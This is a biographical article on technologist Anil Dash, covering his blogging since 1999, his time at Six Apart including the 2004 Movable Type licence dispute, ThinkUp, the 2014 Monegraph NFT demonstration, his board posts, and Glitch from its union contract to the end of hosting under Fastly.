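# Anil Dash: his career in blogging and software companies, and his writing on technology and AI

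## Blogging from 1999 and the first job at Six Apart

Anil Dash (born 1975) is an American technology executive and writer in New York who has kept a blog since 1999. He was the first employee of Six Apart, which made blogging software, and later ran the software company Glitch. People read his views on technology largely because he has built and sold the kind of product he criticises. His own biography, *About Anil Dash*, says that The New Yorker called him a "blogging pioneer" and that he received a lifetime achievement award in 2022 from the Webbys, an annual prize for websites.

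### A blog in 1999

A blog, short for weblog, is a personal website where the author publishes dated entries, newest first, without an editor. In 1999 there were so few blogs that a few dozen people read all of each other's every day, Dash recalled in an interview with Big Think.

Dash's blog began as an exercise. In an interview for WordPress (2013), the blogging program that later overtook his company's, he said he used his long commute to practise writing web pages on a laptop, at first without putting them online. In June 1999 he uploaded the result to dashes.com (the blog is now at anildash.com) and told nobody for months. Bloggers he linked to could still find it, because their web servers logged the pages that visitors arrived from.

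He was then working as a technology consultant, programming Microsoft Office for clients. Later that year, a website called Blogger opened that let people publish entries by typing into a box. Its buttons reminded him of the toolbar in Word, and he realized that whole applications could run on the web. From memory, he thinks he was the first person outside Blogger's team to use it.

Dash's consulting work led him to the music business and then to journalism, according to Mediabistro's *Anil Dash on a Career at the Forefront of Blogging*. From 2001 to 2003 he was a web developer for the Village Voice, a New York weekly newspaper, where his projects included an online guide to the city's nightlife. Dash (2002), in *Village Voice nightguide*, apologised for having been quiet on his blog while he built the guide, and said it was a little more than half finished on the day it opened.

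### What Six Apart sold

Ben and Mena Trott, a married couple in San Francisco, started Six Apart in 2002 and named it after the six days between their birthdays. Salon's *Blogging grows up* (2004) is the fullest independent account of its early years. Mena, a web designer, had started a blog in April 2001 and found that Blogger gave her too little control over how her blog looked and worked. She and Ben, a programmer, both lost their jobs that year, and in October they released their own tool, Movable Type.

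Bloggers installed Movable Type on their own web server, usually space rented from a hosting company. They wrote entries in a browser, and the program put them into page templates and saved the finished pages as files. Changing the design therefore meant rebuilding the site, which could take several minutes. But bloggers got comments, categories and titles for entries, which were not standard at the time, and could change almost everything about the site's appearance. By 2004 Movable Type ran Boing Boing, Gawker and the campaign blogs of both George W. Bush and John Kerry. Dash had tested it before its release, though he first left his copy untouched for months because it was written in Perl, a programming language he didn't know.

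In April 2003, Six Apart announced TypePad, a hosted service that kept the software and bloggers' writing on the company's machines, so users didn't have to install anything. Willison (2003), in *Big news from Six Apart*, quoted a report that welcomed the service because newcomers would not have to rent server space or go through a sometimes difficult set-up. Subscribers paid between $5 and $15 a month.

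Vox came later, and The Blog Herald's *The Low Down On Six Apart (With Anil Dash)* described it in 2006 as half blog and half social network. Users could limit posts to friends and family and add videos and photographs from other sites. Dash did not work on Vox. He told the WordPress interviewer that it was much too complicated, although he thought it had the basic design that Tumblr, a later and far more popular blogging service, got right.

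### First employee, and the first money

Dash's appointment, the TypePad announcement and Six Apart's first outside investment all became public on 23 April 2003. In *I Work for Six Apart*, Dash (2003) explained the move as a choice to leave older industries for one that barely existed. He thought there might be a weblog industry in another year. In 2013, however, he said that he had lost his previous job and had started by helping the Trotts without pay.

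The investment was venture capital, money that investment firms put into young companies in return for shares. Dash had helped write Six Apart's business plan. In *Cancer Capital*, an essay on how venture capital has changed, he put the first round at $600,000, about as much as the company's revenue that year (Dash, 2026). He recalled that the company raised $10 million in 2004, when it was probably making at least $4 million or $5 million a year.

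Contemporary reports confirm the second sum. In *Blogging All the Way to the Bank*, Haley (2004) reported that October that the venture firm August Capital had invested $10 million and that its partner David Marquardt, a Microsoft director, was joining Six Apart's board. The first sum is harder to check. In *Neoteny invests in Movable Type*, Klau (2003) welcomed the Japanese firm Neoteny's investment but wanted to know the amount. More than a year later, The Alarm Clock (2004), which profiled start-ups, still listed it as undisclosed. Dash gave the same $600,000 figure in his 2013 interview, so his account is consistent, but he is the only source for it.

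The revenue figures also depend on Dash's account. The Trotts would not tell the Associated Press in early 2005 what the company earned (Liedtke, 2005, *Couple Build Startup Into Blog Powerhouse*). A rough estimate is possible from the number of TypePad users, which Salon put at about 100,000 in August 2004. If all of them had paid for a full year, the service would have brought in between $6 million and $18 million. The true total must have been well below the top of that range, because the service was only about a year old and still growing, and some users apparently paid nothing. Dash's figure of $4 million or $5 million is therefore believable.

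Six Apart then grew quickly, from six employees in early 2004 to more than 70 a year later, helped by its purchase of LiveJournal, a site for online diaries. Six Apart (2006) announced a third funding round of $12 million. Dash came to regret this expansion. He told the WordPress interviewer that around 2004 the company could have stayed modest and concentrated on TypePad, but it chose to collect blogging services and lost its focus.

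### The licence dispute of 2004

On 13 May 2004 Six Apart released Movable Type 3.0 and began charging many of its users. Earlier versions had been free for personal use, with a request for donations, and had brought in an average of 38 cents per download (Kennedy, 2005, *One year since Movable Type 3.0*). Some hosting companies were serving more than 800 people from a single copy. *Movable Type Update Comes at a Price* (Hicks, 2004) reported that under the new terms one person with up to three blogs still paid nothing, while other personal users owed between $69.95 and $149.95 and businesses between $199.95 and $599.95. Dash, by then vice president of business development, told Hicks that corporate IT departments had needed clear commercial terms.

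Bloggers wrote more than 800 posts in response to the announcement, and most of the quoted ones were furious. Dave Winer, who ran a competing software company, defended Six Apart, arguing that people who used its software owed it money and that the old version remained free. Mark Pilgrim, a programmer with 11 sites on Movable Type, made the most careful objection. The new version would have cost him $535, but he objected to more than the price. Movable Type had never been open source, a term for software whose code anyone may read, change and redistribute. Users could read its code and write extensions for it, but they could not redistribute an altered copy. Pilgrim (2004) wrote that for years this had been "free enough", but he had now learned that the company could reduce his rights with each release. He moved to WordPress, whose makers could not do this because it was open source.

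Six days after the release, Dash (2004) wrote in *Moving Forward* that the licences and prices had been one of his main projects for weeks, and that he felt personally responsible for explaining them so badly. He also announced that he was moving to San Francisco to be closer to the company. Nine years later, he recalled that he had proposed making Movable Type open source on the morning after the launch. Barak Berkowitz, then acting chief executive, preferred to wait a few days. From memory, Dash estimated licence sales over that weekend at about $250,000, which made it hard to tell whether the launch had failed.

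Dash later misremembered, in his own favour, how many users the new Movable Type prices would affect. In 2013 he recalled a survey in which about 98% of users had fewer than three blogs and fewer than five authors, so that only a few heavy users would have to pay. In May 2004, his *Movable Type 3.0 Developer Edition* had directed readers to Mena Trott's explanation of the prices, but her accompanying posts reported that 85% of 2,500 respondents had five or fewer blogs or authors. The other 15% had more, and because the free version allowed only one author and three blogs, some of the 85% would have had to pay too.

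Six Apart relented in June. *Announcing Pricing & Licensing Changes to Movable Type* removed the limit on the number of blogs from every paid licence and offered unlimited personal use for $99.95. Dash told Salon that August that sign-ups had risen since the change. Matt Mullenweg, the lead developer of WordPress, estimated that it then had perhaps 15,000 blogs, a small fraction of Movable Type's following. But WordPress kept growing, and Dash later thought that a shared sense of betrayal had held its early community together.

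In 2013, Dash said that if he could do it again he would explain the plan better, and that a proper consultation would have led to the same prices. That is hard to reconcile with June 2004, when the company dropped the limit on blogs instead of just explaining it. He was probably right that how people felt mattered more than the arithmetic. But Pilgrim objected to the licence itself, which better communication would not have changed, and Dash's own overnight proposal to open the code would have answered that objection.

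### Chief evangelist

By late 2006 Dash's title was chief evangelist, Silicon Valley's term for an employee who promotes a technology to the public. In *What I do for a living*, Dash (2006) called the title ridiculous and said the work was mostly "simple education". He also spent much of his later time at Six Apart selling to companies, which used blogs to keep staff informed. He recalled that a business edition of TypePad made $1 million in its first quarter. By the spring of 2008, after five years at Six Apart, he was working from New York again. Dash (2008) conceded that the company had made a number of mistakes.

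Dash left Six Apart in 2009, on good terms, he told Nakano in *Anil Dashes, From Six Apart to GOV Social Media*. The next year VideoEgg, an advertising company, bought Six Apart, and the two became SAY Media. Vox was already closing, but Dash (2010) noted in *SAY, Goodbye to Six Apart* that the new owners planned to keep Movable Type and TypePad going.

### "The Web We Lost"

By 2012 most people who published anything online did so on Facebook, Twitter or a similar network. In *The Web We Lost*, Dash (2012) listed what they could no longer do. Users of Flickr, the main photo-sharing site of the previous decade, could license their pictures for reuse, and anyone could find those pictures from the open web. The search engine Technorati covered most blogs, whatever software they ran on, and showed authors who was linking to them. Most services accepted pseudonyms. People expected to be able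 to download everything they had posted and take it to a competitor. They could also display material from one site on another without the two companies signing a contract. Many hoped that ordinary people would have their own domain names, so that their addresses would last even if big sites declined.

The networks had undone much of this. Instagram attached little descriptive data to its photos and was barely on the web, Twitter users could not search their old posts, and Facebook was keeping Instagram pictures from appearing on Twitter. Dash granted that the products were impressive and had brought hundreds of millions of people online. He blamed two mistaken beliefs among their makers. One was that giving users flexibility and control must make a product complicated and slow its growth. The other, which he thought worse, was that tight control over users is the best way to make money from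 them over the long term.

Dash wanted the next generation of developers to learn what earlier tools had done and build it in again, and he did not call for people to abandon the networks. He was confident that developers would do this because he thought the industry moves in cycles. The essay spread fast, and five days later he offered some starting points in *Rebuilding the Web We Lost* (Dash, 2012). The following spring he spoke about the subject at Harvard. According to the Berkman Center's *Anil Dash on “The Web We Lost”* (2013), he opened with New York's privately owned public spaces, which look like parks but are plazas that developers provide in return for permission to build higher. In his interview that June, he was more specific and said he wanted a modern version of TrackBack, the Trotts' method for one blog to notify another of a link. Bloggers on separate sites could then converse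 without belonging to the same network.

The best reply came within hours, in a discussion that kzasada (2012) started on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One commenter fully agreed that the older web was better, except that it was harder to use, which was the only thing most people cared about. To take part, you had to buy a domain, choose a hosting company, connect the two, and then choose, install and configure software. A commenter on the community site MetaFilter (2012) similarly said that the general public wants things ready-made.

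Dash's own career supports this objection. Six Apart created TypePad because installing Movable Type put people off, and Dash told Salon in 2004 that Movable Type was never meant to be easy. The objection is strong against the hope that everyone would run their own site, but much weaker against the rest of his list. Downloading your posts, using a pseudonym or choosing a licence for a photograph takes no technical skill, and Flickr, a hosted service with nothing to install, had offered millions of people a choice of photo licences. Facebook and Twitter could have offered all three without becoming harder to use.

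## Expert Labs, ThinkUp, Activate and board roles

When Dash left Six Apart in 2009, many bloggers were moving to Twitter and Facebook. His next two projects, Expert Labs and ThinkUp, depended on what people posted there.

### Expert Labs

Expert Labs was a non-profit project that helped the US government ask the public for advice. After Dash wrote a blog post calling the federal government the most interesting new start-up of 2009, White House officials got in touch. According to a profile by Creative Bloq, a government job would have forced him to close his social media accounts, and the officials persuaded him to run an independent organisation instead. Expert Labs started in November 2009 as part of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, after talks with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The MacArthur Foundation's *Tapping Scientific, Technical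 Expertise in Policymaking* describes the $500,000 grant that funded it.

Expert Labs said it asked policy makers which questions they needed answered, helped programmers build tools to collect the answers, and then prompted scientists and researchers to reply. The first tool was ThinkTank, an open-source program that gathered replies from several social networks. Agencies already invited suggestions on their own websites, but Dash thought this was the wrong place to ask. He told Badger, in *The Next Apollo Project in 140 Characters*, that few people wander onto government sites, and those who do have come for something else.

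The White House was Expert Labs' first client. In February 2010 it asked the public to suggest "grand challenges", ambitious goals for science and technology, by 15 April. The White House's *Grand Challenges of the 21st Century* (2010) recommended Expert Labs' tools for the purpose. For about 48 hours just before the deadline, the White House put the question to its followers on Twitter and Facebook, and it received more than 2,000 replies, according to Government Technology's *National Crowdsourcing Effort Proves the Value*. Suggestions included better early detection of earthquakes and a handheld device to diagnose brain injuries on a football field or battlefield. Users who forwarded the question nearly doubled its audience.

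The wording of the first tweet, "The next Apollo program or Human Genome Project?", was a problem because many people simply picked one of the two. Expert Labs concluded that the prompt was perhaps the most important part of such an exercise. Badger called the result "pretty successful" for a first attempt, and it was successful as a test of collecting replies. But neither Badger nor Government Technology traced any suggestion to a government decision, so it is unclear whether the advice was useful.

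When the project was announced, Science Cheerleader's *Decentralizing expert advice to inform federal science policy* objected that it would consult expert citizens and leave out everyone else. The White House ended up asking anyone who followed its accounts. That met the objection, but Expert Labs noted the difficulty of putting a complicated question to a crowd made up largely of non-experts.

Expert Labs went on to analyse a White House "town hall" held on Twitter and to build the Federal Social Media Index, a live display of how agencies were dealing with citizens online. Expert Labs closed in March 2012. In *Expert Labs Ends and ThinkUp Begins*, Dash (2012) explained that it had always been an experiment with two years of backing. He thought people now knew that the public could reach policy makers through social networks, an idea that had seemed ridiculous in 2009. He did not claim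 that Expert Labs had caused the change.

### ThinkUp

Gina Trapani, the founder of the advice blog Lifehacker, began writing a program called ThinkTank in 2009 to archive her own Twitter activity. She joined Expert Labs early the next year, and the program became ThinkUp in July 2010. According to its documentation, people installed ThinkUp on a web server, and it copied their posts, replies and lists of followers into a database they controlled. There they could search their old tweets or export them to a spreadsheet. Twitter did not offer a way to search old tweets, which Dash complained about in "The Web We Lost".

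After Expert Labs closed, Dash and Trapani turned ThinkUp into a company, with Dash as chief executive. The designer Khoi Vinh, a friend who was helping them, explained in *ThinkUp Transforms* (2013) that the company would host the software itself, much as Six Apart had done with TypePad.

The founders turned to crowdfunding in October 2013 to pay for this. The program then had about 40,000 users, mostly developers, according to The Verge's *ThinkUp launches new crowdfunded app to help users mine data from their* (2013). The article disclosed that Dash was an adviser to The Verge's parent company. The hosted service would cost $5 a month, with no advertising and no sale of users' data. In *ThinkUp and What the Web Can Be*, Dash (2013) wrote that he was tired of only criticising the industry and wanted to prove that a company "can do well by leading with its values".

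The campaign attracted more than 1,000 backers, and ThinkUp opened to the public in March 2014, according to *Gina Trapani*, a speaker biography from the XOXO festival. The media company Bloomberg also invested, according to Global Venturing's *Bloomberg-backed ThinkUp to shut down*.

Subscribers got a feed of short observations about their own behaviour, also available as a daily email. Some were practical, such as the time of day when followers were likely to see a post. Others were meant to be slightly embarrassing, such as a count of how often subscribers talked about themselves. Rubin credited that count with making his tweets less self-centred in *One Way ThinkUp Has Already Started to Change My Behavior*. In *The goal is to make you act like less of a jerk online*, Dash (2015) quoted the New York Times columnist Farhad Manjoo, who after six months with the service was sharing more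 posts by people with few followers. Both reports come from people who liked the product, and nobody seems to have measured its effect on subscribers in general.

ThinkUp could analyse only the data that social networks shared with other companies' software through their application programming interfaces (APIs), and the networks could change the terms at any time. Facebook tightened its API in April 2015, and ThinkUp lost some of its functions. In March 2016 the company was looking for a buyer because subscriptions did not cover its costs, and only Dash and Trapani were still running it, according to TNW's *ThinkUp, a personalized social media insights tool, is up for sale* (2016). Instagram restricted its data in June, and Twitter was planning changes for the autumn.

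Dash announced ThinkUp's closure on 13 June 2016. Business Insider India's *Now is a good time to bury bad news* (2016) and Global Venturing both gave the last day as 18 July. Rowe's *ThinkUp Shuts Down Due to Social Network API Constraints* (2016) put it a month earlier, probably by mistake. In the statement Rowe quoted, Dash said the biggest reason was that collecting data from all the networks had become technically impossible. He added that there were too few subscribers to pay for adapting, and doubted that anyone else could build the same features.

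The networks did shut ThinkUp out, but its business was weak before Instagram's change. In 2013 Dash told The Verge that 1,000 subscribers at $5 a month would make the service sustainable. That is $60,000 a year, barely enough to pay one programmer, let alone to rebuild the software each time a network changed its rules. He had also chosen to depend on companies that he was publicly criticising for closing themselves off. ThinkUp let people keep a copy of their data, but it could make that copy only if Facebook and Twitter allowed it.

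In these years Dash was also a partner of Michael J. Wolf in Activate, a consulting firm for media and technology companies. Ftrain's *Podcast #4* lists him as a co-founder of the firm. In 2015 he and Trapani started Makerbase, a short-lived database that anyone could edit, covering online projects and the people behind them. XOXO's *Anil Dash* compared it to IMDb, which lists the cast and crew of films.

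### The first NFT, or nearly

On 3 May 2014, Dash and the artist Kevin McCoy showed a way to record who owned a digital artwork. They presented it at Seven on Seven, an event where the digital art organisation Rhizome pairs seven artists with seven technologists and gives each pair a day to make something. McCoy makes digital art with his wife, Jennifer. It was hard to sell a collector an original digital image because anyone could copy it perfectly, and people were sharing artists' work on Tumblr without crediting or paying them.

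McCoy and Dash used a blockchain, a record of transactions copied across many computers so that nobody can change an entry unnoticed. They chose Namecoin because it had slightly more room for information than Bitcoin's blockchain. In On the Media's *The NFT Origin Story*, Dash explained that an entry could hold an artwork's location and its owner's name. On stage, McCoy registered a video clip that Jennifer had made. Dash bought it for the $4 in his wallet, and McCoy transferred the title to him on the blockchain. Rhizome's *Seven Big Ideas from Seven on Seven 2014* (2014) confirms the sale and the price.

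Dash and McCoy jokingly named the system Monegraph, short for "monetized graphics", to mock corporate language. The museum audience laughed, but nobody did when the pair repeated the demonstration at a technology conference a week or two later. McCoy then spent about three years building a platform on the idea, and he told Sleek in *What Happened to NFTs, Kevin McCoy?* that it went out of business. Dash was no longer involved by the time it closed.

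Seven years later such records were selling for millions of dollars as non-fungible tokens, or NFTs. "Non-fungible" means that no two are interchangeable. In 2021, McCoy sold the system's best-known entry, *Quantum*, an animation he had registered in 2014, at Sotheby's for about $1.5 million. The system was supposed to settle questions of ownership, but a Canadian company, Free Holdings, sued McCoy and the auction house over who owned the NFT, relying partly on how Namecoin preserves its records. UPI (2023) reported that a judge had dismissed the case.

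Dash had no share in that sale and was unhappy with the market. His essay for The Atlantic, *NFTs Weren't Supposed to End Like This* (2021), focused on a shortcut he and McCoy had taken because they were short of time. An image is too big for most blockchains, so they had stored a link to it. All the popular NFT platforms still used this shortcut. Buyers were therefore paying for a link, often to the website of a start-up that might soon fail, and the work could vanish with the site.

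He also argued that people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency were buying art because there was little else they could spend it on. The blockchains used a lot of electricity, and spammers were selling artists' work without permission. He had some evidence of the spamming from his own company's platform, Glitch, where the most popular app in the first week of March 2021 was a tool that artists were using to block NFT spammers' Twitter accounts in bulk.

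In *Not For Tourists*, Dash (2021) was fairly open to the charge that he shared the blame. He argued that somebody was bound to build the technology, and that a public demonstration made it less likely that anyone could patent the idea and exploit artists with it. He compared this to harm reduction, which accepts that a risky thing will happen and tries to limit the damage. This defence works for patents, but the harms he described in his Atlantic essay came from speculation, theft and wasted electricity, none of which needed a patent. He admitted that it remained to be seen whether the worst could be avoided.

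The Atlantic said in a subheading that Dash and McCoy had "invented" NFTs. Dash pointed out that writers do not choose their headlines, and listed several earlier projects with similar aims. Dash (2021) said in *On "inventing NFTs"* that McCoy had led the work and deserved more of the credit. Dash and McCoy shared a lifetime achievement award from the Webbys.

By November 2021, Dash was torn about NFTs. In On the Media's *A Tech Pioneer Reckons With the NFT Craze He Helped Create*, he said that on some days he wanted to throw the whole thing into the sea, and on others he heard from an artist whose rent it had paid. He expected the bubble to burst but thought NFTs were already "too big to fail", since major auction houses would not give up the income. McCoy later told Sleek that his own platform had gone out of business, "just like everybody else now has", which suggests that Dash was too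 confident, at least about the platforms.

### Boards and advisory posts

Dash has held unpaid or part-time posts at many organisations, and published biographies differ on which ones he still holds. Data & Society's *Anil Dash* lists The Markup among his current boards, while his own biography lists it as a former one. His own biography is also out of date, since it still lists him as working at Fastly, which he left in 2025. The table shows the status of his posts as of early 2026.

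| Organisation | What it does | Dash's role |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, with roots at Fog Creek | Board member, 2011 to 2021 |
| Data & Society | Researches the effects of technology on society | Founding board member, 2013 to 2021, then adviser |
| The Markup | Investigates technology companies as a non-profit newsroom | Former board member |
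| Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) | Defends privacy and free expression online | Current board member |
| Lower East Side Girls Club | Serves girls and families in need in New York | Current chair of the board |
| White House Office of Digital Strategy | Handled the Obama administration's online communications | Adviser, until January 2017 at the latest |
| Obama Foundation | Runs the former president's civic programmes | Former co-chair of its technology advisory council |

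EFF announced his appointment to its board while he was running Glitch. Its board page still listed him in April 2026, although with his old job title, and the podcast Revolution.Social has introduced him as a former head of Glitch who serves on the board. Aspen Ideas' *Anil Dash* shows that he has been on the Girls Club's board since his time at Fog Creek or earlier. That biography also lists the New York Tech Alliance, which later ones omit. Data & Society adds that he advises the publishing site Medium and DonorsChoose, a charity through which people pay for classroom projects, but those entries may be as old as the one for The Markup.

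## Fog Creek Software, Glitch and Fastly

A few months after closing ThinkUp, Dash became chief executive of Fog Creek Software, a New York company well known among programmers. He spent almost nine years on its last product, Glitch, a website where people could build and host small web apps.

### A new chief executive for Fog Creek

Joel Spolsky and Michael Pryor founded Fog Creek in 2000 as a consulting firm, and began selling their own software when the dot-com crash left them short of clients. Their main product was FogBugz, a program for tracking software bugs, which Six Apart used while developing Movable Type and TypePad. Two bigger successes followed, and both became separate companies. Spolsky and the programmer Jeff Atwood created the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow in 2008. Trello, which lets a team plan its work by moving cards around a board, came out in 2011.

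By December 2016 Fog Creek's founders were running other companies. Spolsky ran Stack Overflow, which had 300 employees, and Pryor ran Trello, which had almost 100. Fog Creek still had FogBugz and a new programming tool, then called Gomix. In *Anil Dash is the new CEO of Fog Creek Software*, Spolsky (2016) wrote that he had come to know Dash much better on Stack Overflow's board and thought Dash really understood programmers. He also wrote that the company needed Dash's "soapbox and industry connections" to stay relevant.

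Since ThinkUp failed, Dash had been wondering how best to influence the technology industry, and Activate no longer needed him from day to day. In *I'm at Fog Creek. And we're introducing Glitch!*, Dash (2016) explained that he could not in good conscience keep criticising technology companies from a distance. He thought the best criticism would be to make a better company, and that Fog Creek already was one. He announced the job on 6 December, although the Business of Software conference dated it from October.

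Gomix was previously called HyperDev. After users told Fog Creek that "Gomix" evoked a slur in some Russian communities, the company renamed the product Glitch in March 2017. The name had belonged to an online game by the founders of Slack, the workplace messaging company, and Slack agreed to give it up, according to Glitch's launch announcement. Dash's 2016 post now uses the new name almost throughout, but Gruber (2016) quoted it when it still said "Gomix".

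The company also took the name Glitch in September 2018. It had sold FogBugz earlier that year, so little of what it still sold was associated with the old name.

### How the Glitch platform worked

Suppose a Glitch user finds a Slack bot, a small program that replies to messages in a team's chat, and wants it to give different replies. She presses a button marked "remix", and Glitch gives her a copy of the bot's code and a web address for her own version, leaving the original unchanged.

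The code opens in an editor in her browser, where she finds the replies and types new ones over them. Glitch sends her changes to its servers while she works and runs the new version, so she can try the bot straight away. She doesn't have to rent a server, install anything or upload files. If she gets stuck, another user can join her in the same file, as in Google Docs, and fix the problem. She can also export her code to GitHub, the site where many programmers store their work.

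Dash compared this to "View Source", the browser command that displays a web page's code. Many people of his generation had learned to make websites by copying what they found there. But View Source shows only what a server sends to the browser, and most of a modern app runs on the server itself. A remix copied the server code as well. Dash said he no longer programmed as a hobby because setting up servers had taken so much of the fun out of it.

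Two employees had pitched the idea in 2015. One of them, Pirijan, writing as pketh (2019), recalls in *The First Four Years of HyperWeb/HyperDev/Gomix/Glitch* that some colleagues thought the product would be too simple for professionals and too advanced for everybody else. Spolsky answered that making something 10% easier doubles the number of people who do it. His figure was a guess, but he was right that an easier tool would attract many users, and by 2022 Glitch had 1.8 million a month.

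His colleagues also had a point. When Fastly bought the company, Fastly co-founder Simon Wistow acknowledged that people saw Glitch as a place for toy apps and thought they would have to leave once they got serious. The users who got serious were also the most likely to pay.

### Who paid for it

Spolsky planned to copy GitHub's pricing: Glitch would be free for people whose code was public, and people who wanted to keep their code private would pay. The product had no outside investors in its early years, and Pirijan's text for the website described Fog Creek as "self-funded". The company took venture capital in 2018. Early in 2020, Glitch introduced an $8-a-month subscription that provided more memory and storage and removed the wake-up screen that visitors to free apps had to wait through.

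Free apps were expensive to offer. A blogging program like Movable Type produces finished pages that a server only has to send out, but a Glitch app needed memory and processor time whenever it ran. Dash later wrote that running millions of apps took a lot of time and money, and that people misusing the service had added greatly to the cost, though he did not give a figure. One user on Glitch's forum fondly remembered building an "uptimer", a tool for keeping apps awake, which was against the rules.

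Glitch did not publish its number of subscribers either. If roughly one in every hundred of the 1.8 million monthly users had paid $8 a month, the company would have received about $1.7 million a year. That would have been less than $35,000 for each of the around 50 employees it had in 2020, before server costs.

The investors' money covered the gap for a time. Glitch raised $30 million in 2018. In his 2026 essay on venture capital, Dash described this as one of the biggest first rounds for any consumer product that year. He thought the company's fast growth and its founders' record had justified investors' interest, but he called "over-raising" his biggest mistake at Glitch.

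He judged a company's funding by comparing it with revenue. Six Apart's first round had been worth about one year's revenue, and its second about two. He did not give the ratio for Glitch, but it was surely much higher, because the $8 subscription was still more than a year away. He also did not explain what harm the money did, but most likely it let Glitch hire for revenue growth that never came. He had a similar regret about Six Apart's expansion.

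### The union and the layoffs

In March 2020 Glitch recognised a union of its employees. American employers can refuse to deal with a union until it wins an election supervised by the National Labor Relations Board, and many campaign against the union before the vote. Glitch agreed to accept signed union cards instead of an election. According to CODE-CWA (2020), the organising campaign that the workers joined, 90% of them supported the union. They wanted fair pay across the company and protection from unfair discipline and layoffs.

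The Communications Workers of America (CWA) ran the campaign. Its organising director, Tom Smith, said that management had trusted the workers to decide and had not tried to interfere. Dash said that recognising the union fit Glitch's habit of challenging the industry's norms. Zainab Shah, who managed partnerships at Glitch, said the balance of power was now "a little more in favor of workers".

In May, Glitch laid off 18 people, about a third of its staff. The company said the pandemic had forced it to cut costs. Dash blamed the economy and fierce competition, and said on Twitter that the decision did not reflect the value of the people leaving.

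The union kept negotiating. That year it won a holiday for Juneteenth, which marks the end of slavery in the United States, as CODE-CWA's *Glitch Union Negotiated Juneteenth Off* announced. A full contract took effect on 28 February 2021, after about five months of work. Computer Weekly's *Glitch signs collective bargaining agreement with unionised workers* (2021) set out the terms:

- Glitch could discipline or fire people only for "just cause" and through a set procedure. Most American employers can dismiss staff at will.
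- If Glitch wanted to fill the jobs of the 18 people it had laid off, it had to offer those jobs to them first.
- The 18 would also get severance pay.
- The contract would last 11 months and did not raise wages, which a union spokesperson called "already generous".

Sheridan Kates, an engineer on the bargaining committee, said the workers had left wages out of the contract and kept it short because they "didn't want to hamstring Glitch". In The Verge's *Glitch workers sign tech's first collective bargaining agreement*, she said voluntary recognition had kept the talks from becoming adversarial. Dash agreed, saying the two sides had been "very aligned". The workers and the CWA presented Glitch's management as a model for other technology companies.

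Everyone was celebrating when they said this, but the workers had little reason to flatter Dash, and their account matches his. The contract could not protect them from the company's decline. A right to return to an old job helps only if the employer starts hiring again, and Glitch shrank from around 50 employees in 2020 to 14 by May 2022. The layoffs of 2020 account for only about half of that fall. The contract expired early in 2022, when the union had three members left, and they agreed not to seek another. Beth Allen, the CWA's communications director, explained to Kastrenakes in *Glitch acquired by cloud service provider Fastly* that the cuts had "made it clear that the business was unlikely to recover".

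Dash's biography for the publisher Rosenfeld Media credits Glitch with being the first technology startup ever to recognise its workers' union voluntarily. The best-known rival for the title does not disprove this. Workers at Kickstarter, the crowdfunding site, formed a union a month before Glitch's, but they had to win an election first. The CWA, though, which had every reason to advertise a first, called the recognition only "historic". What it did claim was that the 2021 contract was the first for white-collar technology workers in the United States. (Cafeteria workers at Facebook already had one.)

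The claim about recognition also depends on the word "startup", since Glitch was 20 years old in 2020. Unions had also spread through online media companies, according to Gizmodo's *Software Workers at Glitch Get a Historic Union Contract*. Some of those companies considered themselves technology businesses too. Glitch was certainly among the first, and very unusual in its industry, but the claim that it was the "first ever" is unproven.

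### The sale to Fastly

Fastly bought Glitch on 19 May 2022 for an undisclosed price. Fastly runs a content delivery network, which keeps copies of customers' web pages on servers around the world so that visitors can load them from somewhere nearby. According to SiliconANGLE's *Fastly acquires cloud-based software development platform Glitch* (2022), Fastly also sold security and "edge computing", which means running customers' programs on those servers. A Fastly outage in 2021 briefly took down Amazon, Reddit and The New York Times.

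Fastly already served programmers at large companies and hoped Glitch would bring in hobbyists and smaller firms. It promised to keep the Glitch community intact. All 14 Glitch employees joined Fastly, and Glitch announced it was hiring again. Dash became vice president of developer experience, in charge of Glitch and a new team to help programmers get started with Fastly's products.

Dash told Kastrenakes that he could have raised more money and kept going, but that Glitch would not have stayed independent forever and he was excited by Fastly's technology. The union's account is less positive. Both may be true, since investors were still spending freely in 2021, but a company that has lost most of its staff does not usually have much bargaining power in a sale.

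The arrangement seemed to work for two years. In the 2024 Last Week in AWS interview *Merging Vision, Community, and Technology With Anil Dash*, host Corey Quinn recalled that Dash had assured him the sale was not an "acquihire", a purchase made to acquire a company's staff. Quinn had been sceptical, but Glitch was still running under its own name. Dash said almost everyone who had come from Glitch was still at Fastly. He had also recently taken over Compute, Fastly's edge computing service, and his team was rebuilding Glitch in public, in what he called one of the biggest upgrades in its history.

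### The end of hosting

The upgrade did not save Glitch. In March 2025, after a long silence on the company's blog, Dash published *Do you remember why we named this thing Glitch?* (2025). He admitted that Glitch had been slow to update its software because millions of old apps depended on it, and that newer services were doing the kind of work his team wished it could do. He asked whether the silence was a bad sign and answered "no, not really".

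On 22 May Dash told users that Glitch would stop hosting their apps on 8 July. In *Important Changes are Coming to Glitch*, Dash (2025) cited hosting costs and misuse, but put more weight on competition. He argued that services such as Val Town, Netlify and Deno now made it easy to build and run an app, and that Glitch's ageing system no longer offered anything unique. He denied that "corporate overlords" had forced the decision.

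Users could download their code until the end of 2025. They could also redirect their old addresses to a new host, and Dash promised the redirects would work until at least the end of 2026. In this he kept to his own standard from "The Web We Lost", where he had complained that people could no longer take their work from one service to another.

The announcement itself was received less well. Dash did not call it a closure, and talked about what the Glitch community might become. On Glitch's *Discussion thread*, one user called the title "risible" and asked whether anybody had consulted the users. Another thought that a company with money troubles should have given a year's notice. After the 2004 licence dispute, Dash had blamed himself for explaining a hard decision badly, and some Glitch users made the same complaint about him in 2025.

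Most of the thread was affectionate, though. Several people had learned to program on Glitch, including a computer science student who had started in middle school. Teachers had relied on it too. Sue Smith, who taught with Glitch before she joined its staff, wrote in Glitch's *Until we meet again* (2025) that beginners lost their fear within minutes of making their first website. Her colleague Pomax had already been through the closure of Thimble, a Mozilla Foundation web page editor he had worked on, and had helped choose Glitch as the new home for its users.

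People who had worked on Glitch disagreed with Dash about why it ended. *Saying Bye to Glitch* (Willison, 2025) includes comments from two of them. Jenn Schiffer, the former director of community, compared Glitch to a flower that Fastly had put on a sunny windowsill and then "chose to never water". Pirijan, who had left six years earlier, thought there was still a market for easy web development, but only if enthusiasts were willing to pay for it.

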